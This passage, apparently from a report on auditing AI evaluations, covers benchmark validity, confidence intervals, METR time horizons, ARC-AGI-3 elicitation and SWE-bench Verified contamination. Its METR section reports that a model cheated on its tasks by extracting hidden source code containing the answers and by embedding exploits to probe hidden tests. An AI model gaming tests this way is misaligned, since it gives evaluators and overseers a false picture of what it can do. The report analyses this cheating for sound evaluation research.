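The developer could fill every gap by adding a definition, an error analysis and a page explaining that the problems take several steps and that reasoning means working through several steps. Every presence check would then succeed, and the re-performance checks might too. The justification would still be weak because multi-step arithmetic is a small part of mathematical reasoning, so the test, in Messick's terms, underrepresents the construct.

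Bean and colleagues counted justifications without assessing their quality. An article could count toward the 53.4% if its authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Bean and colleagues also accept that some benchmarks will skip items for practical reasons, and they ask authors to explain each omission. An auditor would then also have to judge whether each explanation is adequate.

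Kane's approach can narrow the disagreement. The audit criterion could require the testers to write down the exact claim, each inference behind it, the evidence for each inference and the most plausible rival explanation. For the developer's claim, one inference would be from these word problems to other word problems, and another from word problems to mathematics in general. Two auditors would probably agree that the file contains evidence for the first inference but not the second. The developer could then test the model on other kinds of mathematics or, more easily, limit the claim to what it has already shown. The auditors might still disagree in harder cases, but each would have to say which inference fails.

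An auditor could also report degrees of support instead of a simple pass. Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* describes how the testing company Cognia ends its technical documentation with a "validity scorecard", in which it evaluates how far the evidence supports a test's intended uses. Cognia was grading its own evidence, but an audit would need an independent grader.

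### Publishing the answers to every item

A different response is to let outsiders test the justification themselves. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (April 2026) proposes that evaluators should normally publish each test item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. Most evaluators already have this data but publish only the totals. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

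One analysis measures an item's discrimination, the correlation across models between the score on that item and the total score on all the others. A good item should be easier for models that do well overall. On MMLU, one item had a discrimination of 0.84. Others were near zero or negative, so models that did well on the rest of the test tended to do no better on those items, or even did worse. Such an item may have a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question.

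A second analysis found a problem that an auditor would probably have missed by reading only the description of the task. Task 15 of the bAbI benchmark is meant to test basic deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers used factor analysis to group items whose scores tended to rise and fall together. If the items measured only deduction, the groups should not depend on the correct answer. Instead, "sheep" was the answer to all 240 items in one group, and "wolf" was the answer to 326 of the 329 in another. Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name.

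The data can also support a benchmark. In MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the researchers identified a group of items that seem to need formal, multi-step calculation. Models' scores on this group correlated with their scores on two other tests of formal reasoning. Scores on groups that seem to need recall or conceptual explanation correlated less with those tests. This is the pattern of convergent and discriminant evidence that Cronbach and Meehl looked for in test X. However, GPT-5 proposed the group labels and people then revised them. The paper treats the findings as descriptive, not definitive.

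Publishing items could make contamination worse, but the paper suggests that developers could use the published items to filter their training data, and that evaluators could hold some items back, restrict access to verified users or delay publication. On the objection that publishing creates extra work, the paper notes that the responses already exist, although somebody would have to maintain the shared archive. For tests of dangerous capabilities, restricted access seems the only realistic choice, and it would be enough for an audit because only the auditor needs the data.

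Item-level data would let a second auditor re-perform part of the adequacy check by repeating the bAbI analysis, which should produce the same groups. The data helps much less with underrepresentation, because no analysis of responses can reveal a skill that none of the items test. If every item rewards memory, all of them may work well at separating models with good memory from models with poor memory. The methods also need many models. The MMLU and MMLU-Pro analyses used 66 and 72, whereas a developer may have run a new hacking test on only two or three. The auditor of that test could read every response but would have too few models for a factor analysis, and would have to judge from the tasks whether they cover enough of the skill.

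## Uncertainty in NIST's accuracy measures and METR's time horizons

Item-level results also let an auditor check a score's margin of error. With the 200 individual scores from the hacking test, an auditor can recompute the margin around the 60% without running the model again. Few benchmark papers report this margin. Its size depends on what the evaluator wants the score to represent.

### The standard error of a score

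If a task scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. The average of n independent tasks has a variance n times smaller, so the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The hacking test has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so its margin of error is 6.8 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so the developer would need four times as many tasks, or 800, to halve it.

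In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) describes the larger pool that this formula assumes as an unseen "super-population" of all the questions the test could have contained. The margin shows how much the score might change with a different sample of questions from that pool.

Real tests often contain groups of related tasks. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get most of them wrong. The simple formula counts each question as separate evidence, so its margin is too small. Miller adds a term for the correlation within groups:

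SE(clustered) = √(SE² + C / n²)

C is a sum over every pair of different tasks in the same group. Each pair adds twice the product of its two scores' differences from the average score. When Miller applied this calculation to Anthropic models, the standard error on DROP, a reading test, rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

Suppose the 200 hacking tasks involve 40 computer systems, with five tasks on each. If the model always solves either all five tasks on a system or none, the test contains only 40 independent pieces of evidence. The margin of error grows from 6.8 to 15.2 points, and the interval runs from about 45% to 75%. An auditor can't calculate this wider margin from the scores alone, without knowing which tasks share a system.

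A model's answers may also vary from run to run. Miller divides the variance of the score into two parts:

Var(score) = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task) / n

Running every task K times and averaging the results divides the within-task part of the variance by K but leaves the between-task part unchanged. In one of Miller's examples, the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A second run of each task cuts the variance by a third, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. A tester who runs the 200 hacking tasks ten times and puts n = 2,000 into the simple formula would get a margin of only 2.1 points, even though the test still has only 200 different tasks.

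Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to get steadier results. Lowering it can make the score depend more on which questions are in the test. It can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% in another of the examples.

### Comparing two models

Developers may want to show that a new model is no better at hacking than its predecessor. Suppose the new model solves 60% of the 200 tasks and the old one solves 52%. If the models had taken separate tests of this size, the margin of error on the 8-point difference would be 9.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

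But both models took the same test, and they probably found many of the same tasks hard. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference on each task first. The standard error of the average difference is

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. With r = 0.5, the margin falls to 6.9 points and the difference becomes statistically significant. A developer who used the unpaired formula could claim that the test found no significant increase in hacking skill, and an auditor with the item-level results could show that it did.

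A small test may also miss a real difference. In one of Miller's examples, two models each answer 198 questions once, and the true difference between them must be 13.2 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With ten answers per question, 7.5 points is enough. So if a developer reports "no significant difference" on 200 tasks, the auditor should ask how small a difference the test was likely to detect.

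### Small tests

These margins rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, examined how well this approximation works on small tests. They simulated thousands of tests with known success rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which testers calculate by repeatedly resampling their results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

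The usual formula for standard error fails when a model gets every task right or every task wrong. This matters for audits because a developer may cite a score of zero to claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if 20 failures proved that the model could never succeed. The Wilson interval, published in 1927, runs from 0% to 16% for the same result. A Bayesian interval that treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand has almost the same upper limit.

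On larger tests with less extreme scores, the choice of method hardly matters. For 120 successes in 200 tasks, the Wilson interval is 53.1% to 66.5% and the usual interval is 53.2% to 66.8%, so both include the 65% limit.

Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual method works with thousands of independent questions, but they don't name a size above which it is safe, because that depends on the test. An audit criterion could avoid this problem by requiring a method that works at any size. For independent tasks scored right or wrong, either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval would do. Related tasks are harder, because in the simulations the clustered standard error also failed on small tests, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups worked at every size. Bayesian methods require a prior, a starting assumption about the likely success rates, so the criterion would have to fix the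 prior in advance to stop a developer from choosing a convenient one.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

An evaluator can use a correct formula and still measure the wrong quantity. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as if they were the same. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

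If a deterministic model solves the same 50 of 100 tasks on every run, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, with no margin of error. But it might solve more or fewer of another 100 tasks of the same kind, so its generalized accuracy has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, and a margin of error of about 10 points.

A second model might have a 50% chance of solving any task of this kind. One run of the test would measure its benchmark accuracy with a margin of about 10 points, and 100 runs would reduce the margin to about 1 point. The same margins would apply to its generalized accuracy, because every task is equally hard for it. For the first model, extra runs would give the developer no new information, and only more tasks would reduce the uncertainty.

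Benchmark accuracy is the right measure for checking whether a model will repeat its performance on a fixed set of company forms. A policy limit on hacking skill should be based on generalized accuracy, because attackers won't restrict themselves to the 200 tasks in the test.

NIST's report demonstrates a way to estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical technique that is common in other fields but not among AI evaluators. A simple version looks like this:

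log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

- p is the chance that a particular AI model answers a particular question correctly.
- The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. It converts a probability into a number that can take any value, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 2.2. The word "generalized" refers to this kind of conversion.
- a is the AI model's ability. It is a fixed effect, which means that the analysis estimates a separate value for each AI model.
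- d is the question's difficulty. It is a random effect, which means that the analysis treats the difficulties as draws from a bell-shaped distribution and estimates how spread out they are. A "mixed" model has both fixed and random effects.

An AI model with a = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with d = 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one with d = 2. To estimate generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages the model's chance of a correct answer over the whole distribution of difficulties, so the estimate covers questions that are not in the test.

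Other researchers had already applied related techniques to AI. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) used a random effect for each sentence in a language test. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) used the log-odds conversion and a fixed effect for each language model.

### NIST's results for 22 models

NIST's researchers tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual general knowledge). NIST's announcement, *New Report*, compares the intervals on GPQA-Diamond. Dividing the standard deviation of all the results by √n gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. These intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, but repeated runs make them narrower, and the mixed model makes them narrower still. The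 accuracy estimates themselves are similar. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The mixed model also estimates how difficult each question is. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so a developer should be careful about using such labels to argue that a test is demanding.

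On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models' results varied less between runs of the same question on the table problems than on the logic questions, but more from question to question. To get a more precise score, a tester would gain more from adding table problems than from rerunning them, and would have more reason to rerun the logic questions.

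The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of them, but different statistical models of the same data may still disagree. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared several methods on benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Methods that treated right and wrong answers as ordinary numbers attributed more of the variance to unexplained noise than methods that used log-odds. On several benchmarks, the Bayesian interval for the variance between AI models included zero, so the data were consistent with all the models being equally good. When different methods give conflicting answers, the paper advises evaluators to conclude that the benchmark cannot support the inference they were trying to make.

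None of these methods can show whether the test tasks resemble the wider population. Bean and colleagues found that most benchmark developers don't sample tasks at random. If the hacking tasks came from beginners' competitions, the interval would apply to other beginners' tasks but not to attacks on a bank. Generalized accuracy thus depends on construct validity, which an auditor would have to judge separately.

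### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports time horizons, which are easier to interpret than a percentage. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

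METR first times people with relevant expertise on each task, then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With a horizon of 4 hours and b = 1, the model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks.

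METR's confidence intervals are more like intervals for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, because they concern what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks. METR partly tested this when it updated its tasks in January. The time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026). METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, the old and new intervals apply to somewhat different populations of tasks.

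In March 2026, METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* and made a further correction that cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. An interval that reflects only variation between tasks does not account for errors in the analysis.

The curve above also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption in an outside reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better.

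The human times are also uncertain. METR uses the average time of successful attempts and treats it as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post with code written almost entirely by AI, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates that this uncertainty widens the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

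### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously evaluated on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

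The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The largest estimate is more than 20 times the smallest and far outside the smallest one's interval. That interval covers uncertainty only under METR's standard rule, so it doesn't show how much the estimate would change under another rule. Combining all three into one wide interval wouldn't help, because they are estimates of different things.

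If METR counts cheating as failure, it measures what the model achieved within the rules. This may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. If METR counts cheating as success, it credits the model with programming work it did not do. Discarding the attempts would be neutral only if the model cheated at random. In fact, discarding them left METR with no data on several particularly informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper limit is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work.

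The tasks also limit the result. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. An estimate of 270 hours therefore extends the curve far beyond the tasks METR tested.

METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An auditor would have to examine that evidence separately, and a trend is weak evidence about one unusual model. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions but that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

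METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The longer tasks should make estimates of long time horizons less dependent on extrapolating the curve. But people have to score the open-ended tasks, so an auditor would also need to know how consistently they did so.

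### Recomputing an interval and choosing a scoring rule

Two auditors who receive the item-level results of the hacking test, with the groups of related tasks marked, should get the same interval if the audit criterion specifies the quantity and the formula. They should also get the same results from a mixed model if the developer supplies the code, apart from small differences where the software uses random numbers. Uncertainty is therefore one of the easiest principles to audit by re-performance. It is also durable, since the Wilson interval is nearly a century old and works as well for hacking tasks as for any other series of successes and failures.

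The choice of quantity is harder to audit, and it can change the result. If a deterministic model solves 60% of the tasks, its benchmark accuracy is certainly below the limit of 65%, but the interval for its generalized accuracy includes 65%. A developer could choose benchmark accuracy after seeing the score. To prevent this, the criterion could require the developer to put the choice in writing before the test, much as accredited laboratories agree on a decision rule with their customers. An auditor could check the date of that record, but would still have to judge whether the quantity suited the claim.

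Cheating needs similar treatment. The criterion could require testers to define it in advance, keep a full record of each attempt and report the score under every plausible rule for counting it, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. A second person could then classify a sample of the attempts to check that the definition gives consistent results. Auditors could agree on whether the testers had done all this and still disagree about which score to use. They might prefer to count cheating as failure when the claim is about useful programming work. But if the claim is that a model is safe to release, counting cheating as failure would discard evidence that the model can break into a test environment, so the developer should have to show that its conclusion also holds under the least reassuring rule.

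## Elicitation effort behind two ARC-AGI-3 scores

A confidence interval also leaves out the effect of the test set-up. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize published two scores for the model on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, on the same games and under the same scoring rule.

### The benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based video games. The model sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody tells it the rules or the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them solved it completely.

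A model scores more on a level if it needs fewer actions:

level score = (actions by a typical human / actions by the model)²

The typical human is roughly the median player among those who completed the level. If that player needed 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1% for the level. ARC Prize limits the credit for beating the human, gives later levels more weight and averages the results over all the games. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the games.

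ARC Prize published 25 of the games and tests commercial models on 55 others. It calls those 55 semi-private because it keeps them unpublished but has to send them to the developers' systems during a test. When the benchmark came out in March, the best model scored 0.5%.

### What the harnesses changed

A model like Astra reasons privately before each move. The two harnesses in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. With the Provider Adapter harness, its private reasoning stays available between requests, and compaction summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

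OpenAI had argued for these features in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move. With both features on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

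ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
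| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with effort set to "none" than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level.

Both headline scores are the best of six results, and ARC Prize runs each test only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Other models had fewer tries. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 30.2% at high effort, the only level ARC Prize had time to test. Astra scored 54.8% at high effort, but the two companies' "high" settings may not involve the same amount of reasoning.

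### The like-for-like score and OpenAI's claim

ARC Prize uses the Standard score for like-for-like comparisons because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn any skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games with that interface.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Its table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the official harness. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used a different harness, with two settings changed to better match real-world use. Many readers missed this. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without the caveat. Astra's score is about eight times Sol's when both use the same harness,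 but almost thirteen times Sol's in the mismatched comparison. ARC Prize considers Astra a major advance but does not claim that it is AGI.

OpenAI still has a reasonable argument against relying on the Standard score alone. It trains and deploys its models to keep their reasoning between steps, so a harness that discards the reasoning may handicap them more than other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute about whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, the test conditions were less equal than they appeared.

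François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded by distinguishing general settings from harnesses built for the benchmark. He accepted settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

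### Comparability and maximum performance

An evaluator can test every model under the same conditions to compare them, or test each model under the conditions that suit it best to find out what it can do. A single score often cannot serve both purposes.

Ranking models or following progress over time requires testing under the same conditions, because otherwise a higher score may only reflect better engineering around the model. A developer who claims that its model lacks a dangerous skill needs to test it under the conditions that bring out its best performance, because an attacker will use whatever set-up works. A company that wants to know how a model will perform in its product should test it under conditions like those of the product.

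*Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, states that evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way, but that whether they should also use the same prompts and settings to produce those answers depends on the purpose of the test. A prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

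Suppose the 60% in the earlier hacking test came from a harness that the developer uses for all its models. The score would help show whether the new model is better than the last one, but not whether it is below the 65% limit, because the same model might solve 75% of the tasks with a harness that suits it.

Testers can also compare models at their best, but only if they put similar effort into each one. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. OpenAI's table therefore compared a model in favourable conditions with one that could have scored much higher.

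ARC Prize has said it will report results from both harnesses, with clear labels. Those labels need to appear wherever the scores do. In late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column without naming the harness for either.

### Tuning on some tasks and reporting on others

Testers who try many set-ups can overstate a score by accident. Suppose they try ten prompts on the 200 hacking tasks, and the model has a 60% chance of solving each task whichever prompt they use. The best of the ten runs will score about 65% on average, by luck alone.

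The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has an elicitation protocol that guards against this. As the International Network restates it, testers divide the items into three sets with no overlap:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, on which they experiment by hand and read the model's responses.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, on which they compare prompts and settings.
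- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which they don't look at during tuning and use only for the reported result.

They also log which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. For each change, they record the reason and how it affected the results. The Network describes tuning on the items used for the final result as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

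With 200 hacking tasks, the testers might use 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final score. The final set is a quarter of the original size, so the standard error doubles, and the margin of error at 60% grows from about 6.8 to 13.6 points. If the developer's decision rule requires the whole interval to lie below 65%, the model could pass after solving up to 116 of 200 tasks (58%), but only up to 25 of 50 (50%). A developer who needs the smaller margin would have to write 150 more tasks for the final set.

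The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of items in the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more than the percentage of items in it. The testers could instead tune on 46 tasks and keep 150 for the final score, with a margin of about 7.8 points. But they would then be more likely to pick a poor set-up, and the confidence interval would not reflect that mistake.

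The split matters most when a developer wants to show that a model *can* do something, because tuning on the reported tasks inflates the score. If the developer wants to show that a model *cannot* do something, an inflated score makes the claim harder to support. A developer could therefore deliberately tune on all 200 tasks and report the highest score as a cautious estimate. Even that score would not be an upper limit, since someone else might find a better set-up.

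ARC Prize found that tuning can carry over unevenly to new tasks when it worked with a team from Duke University. The team built a harness around three public games, and its system solved all three about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize then tried the harness with Claude Opus 4.6 on other public games. The harness raised the score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the score was 0.0% with or without it. This uneven transfer was one reason *ARC-AGI-3* originally excluded harnesses from the official leaderboard.

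### Token budgets and repeated attempts

Testers also decide how long a model may work, usually by setting a limit in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. The UK AI Security Institute found that larger token budgets raise success rates on cyber tasks, and the International Network refers evaluators to this work. A low score on a hacking test may therefore mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

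OpenAI's own cyber results also depend on effort. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, while Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, Sol would have reached about 96% within four attempts. Its much smaller gain suggests that it kept failing the same tasks, so more attempts of the same kind might not have helped much.

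Sol's score on a test of exploiting recently discovered software vulnerabilities also changed with the reasoning level. OpenAI first published 5.5% and later changed it to 11.5%. According to TNW, the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. The lower score is therefore more relevant to what customers can do with Sol, but the higher score is better evidence of what the model itself can do.

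An auditor should also ask how many attempts at a task count as one result. An attacker who can check whether an exploit works needs only one success, so the share of tasks solved within four attempts may describe the danger better than the average success rate.

### When to stop

More effort may always reveal more capability, so testers need a reason to stop. ARC Prize, for example, ends a run when the model has used five times as many actions on a level as the median human. It considers the lost score negligible because the scoring formula squares the ratio of human to model actions, so a model that finished the level after that point would earn only about 4% for it. However, the levels come in a fixed order, so a model that runs out of actions on level 3 of a five-level game also loses levels 4 and 5, which together carry 60% of the game's weight.

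Testers could also stop when extra effort no longer raises the score much, but Astra's results show that a plateau in one setting is weak evidence about the others. On the Standard harness, each step up from low to maximum effort added less than the one before: 21.1 points, then 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4. A tester who changed only the reasoning effort might have concluded that Astra's limit was somewhere in the sixties, but changing how the model kept its memory raised the score to 99.9%.

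For a safety claim, a better rule would have the developer estimate what a capable attacker would spend, add a margin for cheaper computing in future, and fix that budget before the test. Two auditors could then agree on whether the testers spent the budget. They might still disagree about whether the assumed attacker was realistic, but that is a clearer question than whether the testers tried hard enough.

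### From prompt wording to memory

Apollo Research's examples from January 2024 were mostly about the wording and format of prompts, but testers now have to consider much more. *ARC-AGI-3* traces the history of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. Outside researchers began adding it to models in 2022. OpenAI later built step-by-step reasoning into its o1 model, and testers now choose a level of reasoning effort instead of having to ask for reasoning in the prompt.

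*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the main theme of 2025 as the refinement loop, in which software repeatedly revises a model's solution using feedback. Some developers built such loops around commercial models. Tools can also let a model devise its own methods. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, the model wrote its own maze solver and other small programs for individual games.

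Memory has been the decisive setting in 2026, and the options for it are already changing. OpenAI is introducing a way for Astra to keep notes and search earlier parts of its work in Codex, the company's coding product. Compaction, one of the two features behind the 99.9% score, may soon be only one of several options.

A 2024 checklist that covered only the prompt and the number of attempts would have missed the cause of the 37-point gap between Astra's scores. Testers still need to record elicitation, but any list of techniques goes out of date quickly. An audit criterion would last longer if it required testers to report what the model receives, what it can remember, which tools it can use, how much it may spend and how, if at all, it was trained further for the test. That wording covers every technique described here, but it was written with hindsight, and the next important technique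 may not fit it.

ARC-AGI-3 was useful for only a few months. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed scores above 97% for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### What an auditor can confirm from a log

Few evaluators publish enough about elicitation for an auditor to start checking it. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, had two outside coders examine 41 documents, about half of them evaluation papers and the rest released by seven organisations. Only 13% of the documents reported elicitation budgets. The coders often disagreed, and their median chance-corrected agreement was 0.21 across the questions they answered. They mostly disagreed about whether a question applied to a document, so an audit criterion would have to specify which evaluations need a stated budget.

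With a full log, an auditor can check which settings the testers tried, whether they tuned on the reported tasks and whether they stayed within their budget. ARC Prize's records are unusually open, with published test code and replays of individual games. ARC Prize limits each semi-private run to $10,000, but the cheapest Astra run in its table cost $17,332. The limit may have changed or ARC Prize may have made an exception, and an auditor would ask for a record of the decision.

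The auditor could also rerun the best set-up, given access to the semi-private games and a budget of roughly $20,000. One run might not be enough to tell a real discrepancy from chance.

Some facts don't appear in a log. ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so its replays show Astra's moves but not everything the model retained. Commercial models may also use tools inside the developer's system without the tester knowing. And testers can leave out unfavourable runs, although an auditor could look for these by comparing the log with billing records.

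A complete and honest log still doesn't show that the elicitation effort was enough. Someone could have recorded every detail of Sol's 7.8% run without discovering that two settings would make a large difference. The auditor also has to judge whether the effort was enough under a commitment to state-of-the-art elicitation, such as the one in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

An auditor could test part of that judgement by giving an independent team a fixed time and budget to beat the developer's score on unseen tasks. The criterion would set the required margin in advance. If the team beats the score by that margin, two auditors should agree that the developer's effort was inadequate. If the team falls short, the developer's claim is somewhat stronger, but the auditor would still have to judge whether the team was good enough to find anything the developer had missed.

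## Contamination and the end of SWE-bench Verified

A contest like that works only if the tasks are new to both the model and the team. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI said it stopped because models had seen some of the tasks in training and many of the tests were defective.

### How the benchmark worked

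The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a real bug report and the project's code as it stood before the fix. The model must write a fix that passes two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, while the other checks that the rest of the program still works. The project's own fix, called the gold patch, serves as the reference answer.

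Some of these tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software developers screen 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each task, and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to do such work was a key component of one of the risk levels in its safety policy, so errors in the benchmark could affect safety decisions as well as rankings.

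### Defective tests

The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI dropped the benchmark. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

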